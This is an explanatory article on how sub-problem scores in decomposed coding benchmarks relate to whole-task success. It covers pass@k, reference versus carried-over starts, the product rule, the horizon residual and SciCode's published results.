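# Sub-problem scores and whole-task success in decomposed coding benchmarks

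## What do the scores of a decomposed coding benchmark count?

A coding benchmark is a fixed set of programming tasks with automatic checks. Researchers use it to compare language models, or coding agents, which are language models with tools for reading, editing and running code. A decomposed benchmark divides each task into smaller problems, called sub-problems, and scores them separately. Each model gets two scores, one for the sub-problems it solved and one for the whole tasks it finished. These scores can differ widely, and how much the sub-problem score indicates about whole-task success depends on details of the set-up that a published score rarely shows.

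In an invented example, a weather station keeps a file of daily temperatures, with blank entries for days when the instrument failed. The task is to write a program that reads the file, computes the median temperature for each month and writes a report with one line per month. The benchmark divides this task into three functions. `read_readings` takes the file name and returns a list of dates and temperatures, leaving out the blank days. `monthly_median` takes that list and returns the median for each month. `write_report` turns the medians into text. Each function is a sub-problem, and the whole task is the working program.

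### Hidden tests and first attempts

The benchmark decides whether a function is right by running it. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) explained in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* that many different programs can do the same job, so comparing a model's text with a reference solution doesn't measure whether the code works. Their test set, HumanEval, has 164 hand-written problems with an average of 7.7 tests each, and a function counts as correct if it passes all the tests for its problem. A test for `monthly_median` might feed in January readings of 3, 5 and 10 and check that the answer is 5. Hidden tests are tests like this that the model cannot see. The model works from a written description and may write and run its own tests, but it cannot tailor its code to the benchmark's expected answers.

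Work on existing software needs two kinds of hidden test, one for new behaviour and one for old. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) collected 2,294 problems that users had reported in 12 open-source Python projects, together with the developers' own fixes. "Fail-to-pass" tests fail on the old code and pass once the fix is in, so they check the new behaviour. "Pass-to-pass" tests pass both before and after the fix, so they check that the old behaviour survives. The median task has one fail-to-pass test and 51 pass-to-pass tests, and a model solves the task only if all of them pass. If a user of the weather program now wants the report to name the hottest day as well, a fail-to-pass test checks for the hottest day, and the pass-to-pass tests check that the medians are still correct. Agents do break behaviour that used to work. *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements*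 (Feng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) kept rechecking requirements that agents had already met, and 11.4% of those requirements failed a later check.

Hidden tests can be wrong and reject correct code. In *SciCode-Verified*, Hu, Deng and colleagues (2026) found 192 such defects in a single benchmark. Hidden tests may also concern code that the model saw in training. In *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*, OpenAI says it stopped reporting scores on this re-checked subset of SWE-bench because they increasingly reflected exposure to the benchmark during training.

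Most of the scores in this field are first-attempt scores, written pass@1. Language models are partly random, so the same request can produce a working function on one try and a broken one on the next. Chen and colleagues defined pass@k as the chance that at least one of k attempts passes. If a model makes n attempts at a problem and c of them pass, the estimate is

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k),

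where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n. The fraction is the chance that k attempts drawn from the n all fail. For k = 1 the formula reduces to c/n. A model that gets `monthly_median` right in six of eight attempts has a pass@1 of 75% and a pass@2 of about 96%. The benchmark's score is the average over problems, and the average can hide a great deal: Chen and colleagues show three HumanEval problems on which a single attempt by their model passed with probability 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005.

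"First attempt" here means the first submission. An agent may rewrite and rerun its code as often as its budget allows before it submits. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) gave ten agents series of 20 successive requests on real projects, and the agents made a median of 182 to 739 model calls per series, depending on the model. A single run can also be noisy. In the same study, GLM-5.3 completed 46.4% of the series with one attempt at each, and an average of 51.2% over eight attempts. Many published scores rest on a single run, so gaps of a few points between models deserve little weight.

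### Two scores from one set of results

The sub-problem score is the share of all sub-problems solved. The whole-task score is the share of tasks solved completely. Here are results for three invented models on four tasks of three parts each, with the weather report as Task 1. For simplicity, a program in this example works whenever its three functions do.

| Model | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Sub-problem score | Whole-task score |
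|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 9 of 12 (75%) | 3 of 4 (75%) |
| B | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 9 of 12 (75%) | 1 of 4 (25%) |
| C | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 10 of 12 (83%) | 2 of 4 (50%) |

Models A and B each fail three sub-problems. A's failures are all in one task, so it fails only that task, whereas B's are in three different tasks, so it fails all three. Their sub-problem scores are the same because the score counts failed parts regardless of which tasks they belong to. A similar pattern appears in real results on SciCode, a benchmark of research programming, where Hu and colleagues measured two models with sub-problem scores of 51.9% and 51.6% but whole-task scores of 26.6% and 18.8%. The whole-task difference is five tasks out of 64, with one run per model, so some of it may be luck.

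The two scores also weight tasks differently. If one task has fifteen parts and another has three, the longer task counts five times as much towards the sub-problem score and exactly as much towards the whole-task score. (Some benchmarks use partial-credit rules that fall between the two.)

### Whose code lies underneath?

Two of the functions in the weather program depend on earlier ones, so the benchmark has to choose which version of the earlier work they build on. A reference start gives each sub-problem correct earlier work from the benchmark, while a carried-over start gives it the model's own earlier work, right or wrong.

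Suppose the model's `read_readings` wrongly records blank days as zero degrees, but its next function, `monthly_median`, is correct. The January entries are 3, blank, 5, blank and 10, so the median should be 5. Under a reference start, the benchmark's own reader passes on 3, 5 and 10, the function returns 5, and the model gets the point. Under a carried-over start, the model's reader passes on 3, 0, 5, 0 and 10, so the same function returns 3 and fails. Even then, the error would not show up if the test gave `monthly_median` a prepared list instead of starting from the file, because the faulty reader would not run.

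Jin, Tung and colleagues (2026), in *ChainSWE*, ran both protocols on the same 304 bugs, arranged in chains within 54 Python projects. In the reference condition, they applied the developers' fixes for all earlier bugs before the agent began. In the carried-over condition, the agent's own patches stayed in place, and the chain continued even after a failed bug. Averaged over seven models and three agent configurations, the success rate per bug was 58.9% in the reference condition and 36.5% in the carried-over condition. A sub-problem score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the protocol. The carried-over protocol also has two variants, because the agent may or may not keep its memory of the earlier conversation along with the code. Jin and colleagues tested the two separately and found almost no difference on average.

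A model that solves all three parts of the weather task from reference starts has shown that it can write each function when the others are correct, but nobody has yet run a program made entirely of the model's own code. Some benchmarks count this as solving the whole task, although it is a weaker achievement than that term suggests.

### What the authors of a decomposition supply

A programmer who gets only the request for a weather report has to decide to split the job into reading, computing and writing. The decomposed version supplies that plan, the order of work, and the interfaces, meaning each function's name, inputs and outputs. *SWE-Milestone* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs the development of seven software projects as 98 milestones with a graph of their dependencies, and gives agents their tasks in an order that follows the graph.

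Benchmark authors fix interfaces so that hidden tests, which call a function in one particular way, don't reject valid designs. For example, a model might write a reader that returns a separate list for each month when the tests expect one long list of dates and temperatures. According to *RealSWE* (2026), the widely used benchmark SWE-bench Pro attaches function signatures to its tasks to reduce such false failures. Reference starts raise the same difficulty. *Benchmarking the Residual* (Peng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) points out that a valid solution to one stage may not fit the next stage's starting point if the benchmark authors built that starting point from their own reference solution. The paper also stresses that the number of stages is the benchmark authors' choice, not a property of the task, and that showing a model the goal of a stage gives it information it would otherwise have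 had to work out.

Feng and colleagues provide a rough measure of how much this help improves results. They gave 12 models the same 61 development tasks in different ways, with the same final tests each time. When the models received all the requirements at once, they completed 40.3% of the tasks. When they received the requirements one after another in a sensible order, they completed 51.6%, and every model improved. Corrective messages about failures raised the figure to 64.1%. The 11-point gain probably overstates the effect of the order alone, because each new request also gave the model another round of work on the code. *CodeWalk* (2026), at the opposite extreme, requires a model to solve several problems inside one program without giving it an order, a separate prompt for each problem or the number of problems.

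### Why divide tasks at all?

One reason to decompose tasks, despite the help it gives the model, is to get finer-grained scores. Four whole tasks allow only five possible scores, from none solved to all four, while twelve sub-problems allow thirteen. Long tasks are expensive to build and run, so benchmarks often have few of them. Cuadron and Gupta put the margin of error for a benchmark with seven whole tasks at about 30 percentage points either way. Sub-problems help, but less than their number suggests, because three functions from the same weather program share a subject and a description, and a model that misreads the description may fail all three.

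Sub-problem scores also measure ability in models too weak to solve a whole problem. *SciCode* (Tian, Gao and colleagues, 2024) introduced a benchmark on which two of the tested models solved about 15% of the sub-problems but no whole problems. Whole-task scores alone would not have distinguished these two from a model that could not program. Chen and colleagues describe how an earlier benchmark, APPS, released in 2021, reported the share of tests passed alongside the share of programs fully correct because the latter was so low.

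Separate tests also help show whether a failed report might have come from the reader, the median or the text. They do this less reliably when errors carry over, since the faulty reader above first appears as a wrong median. *SlopCodeBench* (2026), a benchmark in which agents repeatedly extend their own program, reruns all earlier tests at each new checkpoint, so one early mistake can fail every later checkpoint. It therefore also reports whether the code passes the tests for the current checkpoint alone.

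### Three meanings of "predict"

The question of whether sub-problem scores predict whole-task success can mean any of three things, and evidence about one is often little help in answering the others.

Readers may want to know what share of whole tasks a model will finish if it solves 75% of the parts. The simplest estimate is the product rule, which multiplies the success rates of the parts. For three-part tasks, it gives 0.75³, or about 42%, for both A and B, which is far too low for A and too high for B.

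They may only want to rank the models. In the table, C beats A on sub-problems but loses to it on whole tasks, so sub-problem scores can get the ranking wrong too. But they can also rank models correctly even when they are poor estimates of whole-task scores. *Priming* (2026) reports both SciCode scores for four models of one size and three of a larger size. Within each size, both scores gave the same ranking, although sub-problem scores are typically three to four times higher than whole-task scores.

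Total scores are a poor guide to which tasks a model will solve. In one of the 2023 SWE-bench experiments, two models solved 110 and 91 problems, but the first solved only 42% of the problems that the second did. Both solved fewer than one problem in twenty, so chance may have decided many of the results. Cuadron and Gupta found a much more regular pattern among 2026 models. On the first attempt, all ten of their agents completed the same 16% of the series, and all ten failed to complete another 16%. If the agents had failed independently of one another, we would expect fewer than one series in each group. Stronger models solved more of the same requests, which suggests that the difficulty lies largely in the requests themselves. *Agent psychometrics* (2026) tries to predict which tasks a model will solve, using ratings from 1 to 5 on features such as the specialist knowledge a task requires.

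In all three senses, it matters whether the sub-problem and whole-task scores come from the same run. If they do, and a task counts as solved when its parts pass, anyone with the full results can get the whole-task score by counting, so there is nothing to predict. A prediction is informative when the sub-problem scores come from reference starts and the whole-task score comes from a separate run without that help. Peng and colleagues recommend this comparison, with the prediction computed before anyone looks at the full run.

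## What whole-task success do sub-problem scores imply?

A prediction of this kind needs a rule for combining several success rates into one. Probability theory has an exact one, the chain rule. Suppose a model writes the three functions of the weather program in order, and the program works only if all three do. Then

P(whole task) = q₁ × q₂ × q₃.

q₁ is the chance that `read_readings` is correct, q₂ is the chance that `monthly_median` is correct in runs where `read_readings` is correct, and q₃ is the chance that `write_report` is correct in runs where both earlier functions are correct. If `read_readings` is correct in 90 runs out of 100, and `monthly_median` is also correct in 72 of those 90, then q₂ is 80%, and both functions are correct in 0.9 × 0.8 = 72% of runs. The rule doesn't assume that the stages are independent, because q₂ and q₃ account for any dependence between them.

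### Conditional rates and averages

Benchmarks rarely publish conditional rates. With a carried-over start, they usually report the share of all attempts at a stage that passed, including attempts on top of broken code. This share can be very different from the conditional rate. *Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026) gave nine models 69 tasks of 5 to 15 steps each. Each step is a substantial request, such as moving an interpreter for the Lua programming language to the next version of Lua, and the agents kept their own code throughout. Across all models, they passed about 35% of the steps, with a rate of 70.2% on steps that came after a success and 14.1% on steps that came after a failure. Only the 70.2% rate matters for whole-task success here, because one failed step fails the task.

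The median task has eight steps. Raising the 35% average to the eighth power predicts success in about 0.02% of runs. Using 35% for the first step and 70.2% for the other seven gives 3%. The models solved 8.7% of the tasks on average. Some tasks have fewer than eight steps, which explains part of the remaining gap. Another part is that 70.2% is the success rate given one earlier success, while the chain rule needs the rate given that every earlier step succeeded. That rate is higher because agents that have passed six steps in a row tend to be stronger models working on easier tasks.

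Some definitions of step success deliberately ignore errors in earlier steps. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) counts a step as correct if the model handles its input properly, even when that input is wrong. By that standard, the function that returned a January median of 3 from a list with two false zeros was correct.

### Equal and independent parts

If success on each part is independent of success on the others, each conditional rate equals the ordinary rate, and the chain rule becomes the product rule. If every part also has the same success rate p, a task with n parts succeeds with probability pⁿ. Peng and colleagues give the example of an agent that makes four independent repairs, each with an 80% chance of success. It completes all four with probability 0.8⁴, or about 41%. This fall from 80% to 41% is compounding, and it occurs even though the agent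 is as likely to succeed on the fourth repair as on the first.

The same formula gives the length at which success drops below a chosen level s. Solving pⁿ = s for n gives

n = log(s) / log(p).

For p = 80% and s = 50%, n is 3.1, so the chance of success is just above half with three parts and below half with four. At p = 95%, it falls below 80% at the fifth part and below half at the fourteenth. A claim about how long a task a model can handle therefore needs a stated success level. Sinha and colleagues derive the formula by assuming that accuracy is constant and independent from step to step and that the model never corrects a mistake. They use these assumptions for illustration, and in their own experiments they found that accuracy changes over a task.

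Measured success rates can fall faster with length than the formula predicts. In *FeatureArc* (2026), agents build a software feature over several requests. They completed the feature in 44.4% of runs on two-stage tasks, which corresponds to 67% success per stage. At that rate, they should complete five-stage tasks in 13% of runs. On tasks with five or more stages, they succeeded in only 1.5% of runs, or two runs. Longer features may have harder stages as well as more of them, so the comparison doesn't show that length itself caused the shortfall.

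### What an average allows

Without independence, an average leaves a wide range of possible results. Suppose a model gets each of the three weather functions right in 80% of tasks. Over ten tasks of this shape, that makes six failures, two for each function. If the failures all fall in the same two tasks, the other eight tasks succeed and the whole-task score is 80%. If they fall in six different tasks, only four succeed and the score is 40%. Independent failures would give about 51%. Aksu (2026), in *Odds Law*, states the general limits for parts with success rates p₁ to pₙ:

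1 − [(1 − p₁) + … + (1 − pₙ)] ≤ P(whole task) ≤ the smallest pᵢ.

When the left side is negative, the lower limit is zero. For three-part tasks with 75% of the parts solved, the limits are 25% and 75%, which are the whole-task scores of models B and A in the earlier table.

The range widens as tasks get longer. With five parts at 80% each, any whole-task score from zero to 80% is possible. The range is much narrower when failures are rare. Ten parts at 99% each allow only whole-task scores from 90% to 99%, and the product of the part scores, 90.4%, is close to the bottom of that range. If such a model finished only 60% of the whole tasks, the same failures could not explain that score, however they were spread across tasks. Either the parts failed more often in the full run than they did separately, or something other than the parts went wrong.

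For given success rates on the sub-problems, whole-task success is higher when failures occur together. If two sub-problems each succeed 80% of the time and always fail together, the whole-task success rate is 80%, not the 64% given by multiplying their rates. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) argues instead that positively correlated errors push success on long tasks below the product. Its derivation rests on the fact that correlation makes the number of failures per run more variable, but that means more runs with no failures as well as more runs with many.

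Error propagation has a similar effect on the two scores. If a broken reader also breaks the median and the report, the sub-problem score drops by two more parts, but the whole task had already failed. Multiplying carried-over averages then underestimates whole-task success. A defect that the earlier stage's tests miss is an exception, because it can spoil a run that looked successful up to that point.

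### Tasks of unequal difficulty

The average also hides differences between tasks. Suppose a benchmark has four-part tasks, and a model has a 95% chance of success on each part of the easy half and a 5% chance on each part of the hard half. Its average success rate per part is 50%, which gives a naive whole-task estimate of 0.5⁴, or about 6%. But the model completes 0.95⁴, or 81%, of the easy tasks and almost none of the hard ones, so its whole-task score is about 41%. The naive estimate is too low by a factor of more than six, even though the parts are independent within each task.

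This is probably one reason why Zeng and colleagues' results are better than a simple power would predict. Their strongest model, Claude Opus 5.5, passed 56.8% of steps and solved 18.5% of tasks. Even if every task had only five steps, the benchmark's minimum, 0.568⁵ would predict that it solved only 6%. The tasks did differ greatly in difficulty. The model solved 34.7% of the tasks that involved making existing code faster, but only 8.8% of those that involved updating software through successive versions of a standard.

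The remedy is to multiply the sub-problem success rates within each task, then average the products across tasks. In *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, Milletarì and Kundu (2026) consider a related quantity, the chance that an agent succeeds at one task k times in a row. They also compute it for each task before averaging, because raising the pooled success rate to the kth power generally gives a different quantity.

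Differences in success rates among a task's parts lower the predicted whole-task success for a given average. If three parts succeed 95% of the time and the fourth 35% of the time, the average is 80% and the product is 30%, compared with 41% if all four parts succeed 80% of the time. Predicting whole-task success therefore requires a rate for each part of each task, which a benchmark that publishes only one overall percentage doesn't provide.

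Estimating so many rates from a few attempts introduces another error. Suppose a model passes a part in six of eight attempts, and we want the chance that it would pass four times in a row. The obvious estimate is (6/8)⁴, or 32%. Milletarì and Kundu explain that this is too high on average, because the same chance error enters all four factors, and an overestimate raises the product more than an equal underestimate lowers it. The unbiased estimate is C(6, 4) / C(8, 4), or 21%. Multiplying separate estimates for four different parts avoids this bias if the attempts are independent. With one attempt per part, this means counting the tasks in which every separately tested part passed.

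### What multiplication leaves out

Even when done correctly, multiplying the rates gives only the chance that every listed part works. In a full run, the model may first have to decide what the parts are. In *Compositional Hardness of Code in Large Language Models*, Wolf, Rothberg and colleagues (2024) multiply the chance of producing each valid decomposition by the chance of then implementing it, and add up the results to get the chance of whole-task success. A model that finds a workable plan 90% of the time and then implements it 41% of the time succeeds about 37% of the time. They also argue that solving several problems in one context, the text a model is working from, can be harder than solving them separately, because the problems interfere with each other. Their proof assumes a particular kind of interference, and their experiments used small and mid-sized models that are now old.

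The model also has to join the parts. In *Imaging-101*, Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) separately tested plans, individual functions and complete programs for reconstructing images from scientific measurements. They list pipeline integration among the systematic difficulties of the seven models they evaluated, which suggests that the product should include an extra factor for integration.

The *FeatureArc* results show a gap of this kind. Agents passed the first stage in 62.7% of runs and first failed at a later stage in 13.2%, but they passed a final check of the complete feature in only 28.5%. At least a fifth of all runs must therefore have passed every stage's own tests and then failed the final check.

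Checking and retrying can change the success rate of each part. *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?* (2026) models an agent that inspects each part before moving on. If it catches a share c of its errors, repairs a share r of those it catches, raises a false alarm about a share f of its correct parts and breaks a share b of the parts it wrongly suspects, its success rate per part becomes

p′ = p(1 − fb) + (1 − p)cr.

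Suppose an agent gets each part right with probability p = 80%, then catches half its errors and repairs 80% of those. If it also wrongly suspects 10% of its correct parts and breaks half of those, its success rate per part after checking, p′, is 84%, and its success rate on four parts rises from 41% to 50%. If it suspects 30% of its correct parts instead, p′ falls to 76% and success on four parts falls to 33%. The product rule misses this effect only if the full run allows more or less checking than the separate tests did. If the agent could test its code before submitting each part, its sub-problem score already includes the effect of checking.

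It is harder to account for models that repair an earlier stage while working on a later one. While writing `write_report`, a model may notice that January is full of zeros and go back to fix the reader. The finished program then works although one stage initially failed, so a benchmark that tests only the finished program can report a whole-task score above even the upper limit given earlier. It is unclear how often this happens. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) had an AI model annotate 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In 72% of the runs, evidence against the error had appeared before the failure, and in 88% of those no agent acted on it. The sample contains only failures, so it can't show how many other runs the agents rescued.

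A model may also reach the goal without solving all the listed parts. This seems to have happened in *APIFlow-Bench* (2026), by Wan, Nourian and colleagues, which tests long sequences of requests to web services rather than programming. Multiplying the separate success rates predicted that 19 models would complete 41.4% of tasks with 20 parts, but they completed 74.4%. For two-part tasks, the prediction and result agreed almost exactly. Wan and colleagues suggest that agents could skip some parts, because the graders checked only the final part and the earlier parts it depended on. Successful runs had a median of only 14 requests. They also suggest that a model that handles the early parts of a task tends to handle the later ones. The prediction already used separate rates for each model and each simulated service, which limits how much of the gap this second explanation can account for.

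*Planner-as-Router* (2026) reports a gap in the other direction, with 27.8% success where multiplying the sub-problem scores predicted 43.1%. This is weak evidence because it comes from a small pilot with a confound, which the paper acknowledges. Still, the product rule can overestimate whole-task success as well as underestimate it.

### The horizon residual

Peng and colleagues propose measuring the size of the miss. They run the agent on each stage from a prepared starting point, multiply the success rates to get a predicted whole-task rate, and compare it with the rate in ordinary full runs. The horizon residual is

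Γ = ln(P_predicted / P_observed),

where ln is the natural logarithm. A positive value means that the agent did worse in the full run than its results on the stages predicted, zero means that the two agree, and a negative value means that it did better. In the example of the four repairs, the prediction is 41%. If the agent completes only 10% of full runs, the residual is ln(0.41/0.10), or 1.41 nats, the unit for natural logarithms. The agent succeeded about a quarter as often as predicted. The figures from Wan and colleagues would give −0.59, although their selective grading means that the two sides don't measure quite the same work.

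If the full run has tests at the same stages, the residual can be split between them. Let qᵢ be the success rate on stage i from the prepared start, and rᵢ the rate in full runs that have passed every earlier stage. The observed whole-task rate is the product of the rᵢ, so the residual is the sum of ln(qᵢ/rᵢ) over the stages. Peng and colleagues give illustrative terms for the four repairs, which correspond to these rates:

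| Repair | From prepared start (q) | In the full run (r) | ln(q/r) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 66% | 0.2 |
| 2 | 80% | 49% | 0.5 |
| 3 | 80% | 44% | 0.6 |
| 4 | 80% | 72% | 0.1 |
| All four | 41% | 10% | 1.4 |

The third repair contributes most, but the problem may have started with a defect that the tests for an earlier repair missed.

The logarithm makes the residual very sensitive to small success rates. If mᵢ independent attempts give the rate for stage i, and m₀ independent full runs give the observed rate, the variance of the residual is approximately

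Σ (1 − qᵢ)/(mᵢqᵢ) + (1 − P_observed)/(m₀P_observed).

With 50 attempts at each repair and 50 full runs, the first term is 0.02 and the second is 0.18. A rough 95% interval for the residual runs from 0.5 to 2.3, so the prediction could be 1.7 to 10 times the true success rate. Nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the full runs, so more attempts at each repair would hardly reduce it. With 200 full runs, the interval narrows to between 0.9 and 1.9. If no full run succeeds, the residual has no finite value.

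The formula also assumes that the estimates are independent, which they aren't if they come from the same tasks. Peng and colleagues say the formula then understates the uncertainty, which is right when the stage estimates rise and fall together. But when the predicted and observed rates rise and fall together, part of the error cancels in their ratio, which reduces the uncertainty. Peng and colleagues recommend repeatedly sampling whole tasks from the results at random, with replacement, and measuring how much the residual varies, which works in both cases.

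### A fair comparison

The residual is meaningful only if the separate runs and the full run differ as little as possible. Peng and colleagues require both to use the same agent, with the same prompt, tools, memory and surrounding software. They also want researchers to decide in advance on the stages, the tests and how to treat near-zero rates.

Time budgets are harder to match. Four repairs with an hour each give the agent four hours, while a full run may allow only two. Matching the time per stage and matching the total time can give different predictions, so they recommend reporting both where possible. The difference will matter less if agents don't use all their time. In Zeng and colleagues' experiments, only 12% of failed steps came within five minutes of the time limit.

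A prepared start may replace the agent's faulty code, clear its memory and tell it the next goal all at once. Each change can help, and the residual doesn't separate their effects. Errors in the tests also affect the comparison. Peng and colleagues cite an audit in which an AI judge disagreed with the verdicts of purpose-written tests 1.4% of the time, but with those of tests taken from existing projects 32.4% of the time. An error rate of 32.4% could easily produce a small residual on its own.

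Even a large and precise residual doesn't identify a cause. The agent may have lost track of its goal, built on its own bad code or failed to combine sound parts. To test one of these explanations, researchers have to change one thing, such as by clearing the agent's memory at intervals, and then measure the predicted and observed success rates again. Correlations within ordinary runs are weaker evidence. In one benchmark that Peng and colleagues discuss, the agent condensed its history partway through 71 runs, and none of them succeeded, compared with 8.9% of the other runs. Condensing may have caused the failures, or the agents may have needed it because they were already struggling.

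The sign of the residual can also depend on how the benchmark divides the task. Suppose an agent completes 50% of full runs and passes each stage 80% of the time, whether the task has two stages or four. With two stages, the prediction is 64% and the residual is +0.25. With four, the prediction is 41% and the residual is −0.20. The same full runs therefore look worse than predicted with two stages and better than predicted with four. This can happen with prepared starts because each new boundary gives the agent fresh code and a fresh goal. True conditional rates from the full run would avoid the problem, since their product is the same however finely the task is divided. Peng and colleagues recommend computing the residual for several reasonable divisions and drawing a conclusion only if the sign is the same in all of them. They found no published study that had carried out their full procedure.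 ChainSWE and SWE-Milestone come close, since both compare prepared with carried-over starts, but neither combines the separate rates into a prediction for the whole task.

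## How do the two scores of SciCode compare?

SciCode has reported both scores since its release in 2024, so its results allow a direct check of the product rule. It contains 80 programming problems, divided into 338 sub-problems, from 16 scientific subfields, including optics, ecology and quantum chemistry. Most of the problems come from scripts that scientists use in their own research. Tian and colleagues set aside 15 problems for development and kept the other 65, with 288 sub-problems, as the test set. A test problem has 4.43 sub-problems on average.

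Each sub-problem is one Python function, and SciCode has two kinds of test for it. SciCode's *FAQ* illustrates them with a simulation of atoms in a closed box. A numerical test compares the atoms' final positions and velocities with stored values, while a domain-specific test checks that energy and momentum stay the same, as physics requires.

In SciCode's standard setup, each function builds on the model's own earlier functions. An easier version adds background text in which scientists explain the relevant equations. In both versions, a model solves a problem only if it passes every sub-problem and its complete solution also passes. SciCode supplies the code for three sub-problems because they would otherwise allow too many different answers.

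### One problem in three functions

One of the problems concerns the Haldane model, which describes electrons on a hexagonal lattice. The task is to compute a table of Chern numbers, which are whole numbers that determine how such a material conducts electricity along its edges. Tian and colleagues divide it into three functions:

- `calc_hamiltonian` takes an electron's momentum and the properties of the material, and returns a 2 × 2 matrix that describes the electron's energy. A test compares the matrix with a stored one.
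- `compute_chern_number` evaluates this matrix over a grid of momenta and combines the results into one Chern number.
- `compute_chern_number_grid` repeats the calculation while varying two properties of the material. One test uses 40 values of each, which makes 1,600 Chern numbers.

The function in the last sub-problem has the same name, inputs and outputs as the whole program, so testing the complete solution adds little to testing that function. The UK AI Security Institute's version of SciCode doesn't require a separate test of the complete solution and counts a problem as solved when all its sub-problems pass.

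A mistake in the matrix can spoil all three functions, but some mistakes may affect only the first. One term in the matrix shifts both energy levels by the same amount and has no effect on the Chern number. A model that leaves out this term fails the first test but can still pass the other two. Its final table is then correct, but SciCode counts the problem as unsolved.

### The 2024 results

Tian and colleagues gave each of 15 models one attempt at each sub-problem. The table gives the number of problems solved, out of 65, in brackets.

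| Model | Sub-problems | Whole tasks | Sub-problems, with background | Whole tasks, with background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 28.5% | 7.7% (5) | 34.0% | 10.8% (7) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 26.0% | 4.6% (3) | 35.4% | 12.3% (8) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new) | 25.3% | 4.6% (3) | 37.2% | 10.8% (7) |
| GPT-4o | 25.0% | 1.5% (1) | 35.4% | 9.2% (6) |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9% | 1.5% (1) | 33.7% | 9.2% (6) |
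| o1-mini | 22.2% | 1.5% (1) | 34.4% | 13.8% (9) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 21.9% | 1.5% (1) | 30.6% | 7.7% (5) |
| Claude 3 Opus | 21.5% | 1.5% (1) | 26.7% | 4.6% (3) |
| DeepSeek-Coder-v2 | 21.2% | 3.1% (2) | 27.1% | 4.6% (3) |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 19.8% | 1.5% (1) | 33.0% | 10.8% (7) |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 17.0% | 1.5% (1) | 25.7% | 4.6% (3) |
| Qwen2 72B | 17.0% | 1.5% (1) | 22.2% | 4.6% (3) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 17.0% | 0% (0) | 25.7% | 4.6% (3) |
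| Mixtral 8x22B | 16.3% | 0% (0) | 20.8% | 3.1% (2) |
| Llama 3 70B | 14.6% | 0% (0) | 20.8% | 1.5% (1) |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved three of the 65 problems and GPT-4o solved one, so a threefold difference in whole-task score comes from only two problems. The 95% intervals are about 1% to 13% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and almost zero to 8% for GPT-4o. Eight models solved one problem each, though their sub-problem scores ranged from 17% to 25%. SciCode's *Leaderboard* ranks models by whole-task score and breaks ties by sub-problem score, so the sub-problem score decides the order of these eight.

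The two scores rank the models similarly. In the standard setup, Spearman's rank correlation between them is 0.81 across the 15 models, where 1 means the same order and 0 means unrelated orders. Tied models share the average of their ranks. Of the 105 possible pairs of models, only five are in opposite orders under the two scores. All five involve DeepSeek-Coder-v2, which solved two problems, while five models with higher sub-problem scores solved one each. If it had solved one problem fewer, no pair would be in opposite orders.

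With background text, the models solved more problems, and the correlation between sub-problem and whole-task scores was 0.90. The background raised whole-task scores proportionally much more than sub-problem scores. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's sub-problem score rose by about a third, from 26.0% to 35.4%, while the number of problems it solved rose from three to eight. The top models still ranked differently on the two scores, as o1-mini solved the most problems, nine, but had only the fourth-highest sub-problem score.

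### Does the product rule fit?

If Claude 3.5 Sonnet had an independent 26.0% chance of solving each sub-problem, it would solve a whole problem of average length (4.43 sub-problems) about 0.3% of the time (0.26^4.43), or about one-sixth of a problem out of 65. The model actually solved three, about 18 times as many.

Much of this gap, and possibly all of it, comes from using the average length. At 26% per function, a model solves a one-function problem 26% of the time, a three-function problem 1.8% of the time and a nine-function problem almost never. Ten one-function problems would give 2.6 expected successes. SciCode does contain one-function problems. In the dataset that Hu and colleagues released, the task on Lanczos iteration, a method for simplifying large matrices, has the same description as its first sub-problem, so a single function completes the task.

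The right calculation raises 26% to the length of each problem separately and then averages the results. This requires the full distribution of lengths, but Tian and colleagues give only the median, three, and the maximum, 15. If the median of three also holds for the test set, the average must lie between about 0.9% and 13%. The low end applies if about half the problems have three functions and the rest have 15, and the high end if nearly half have one function. The observed 4.6% is within this range, so the 2024 results don't contradict the product rule when it is applied problem by problem.

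They do not confirm it either, because differences in difficulty between problems, or errors that spread from one function to the next, could also have raised the whole-task score. Both scores come from the same run, so comparing them shows only how the failures were distributed.

### Supplying correct earlier code

Tian and colleagues also supplied correct solutions to the earlier sub-problems and plotted the success rate on the next one against the number supplied, from one to twelve. The success rate generally rose up to nine solutions, apart from a dip at seven, and then declined. They suggest that the earlier solutions serve as worked examples, and that very long prompts may cause the decline.

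A few hard functions could also produce both the dip and the decline, because each point on the curve covers different sub-problems. Any problem with two or more functions contributes to the first point, but only problems with at least eleven contribute to points beyond nine. The median problem has three functions, so most drop out long before then. The curve also gives no overall score to compare with the standard setup, so it can't show how far errors in earlier code lowered Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 26.0%.

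### Later leaderboards

Most recent SciCode scores cover only the sub-problems. *All evaluations*, the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis' list of its tests, describes SciCode as 288 test sub-problems. The research group Epoch AI republishes the company's results and explains that they measure the share of sub-problems solved. Hu and colleagues recorded the leading scores in July 2026: 60% for Claude Fable 5, 59% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and Kimi K3, and 56% for GPT-5.6 Sol, the same as its predecessor GPT-5.5. These are all well above the best scores of 2024, which were 28.5% without background text and 37.2% with it, but they don't measure how many whole problems the models could finish.

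Whole-task scores are harder to find. Princeton University's HAL leaderboard, which runs SciCode with different agent programs, has stopped adding new models for now. Its best score is 9.2%, or six of 65 problems, which both o3 and o4-mini reached. Berkeley Lab's *About SciCode* lists whole-task scores with background text up to February 2026, when Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 17 problems, or 26.2%.

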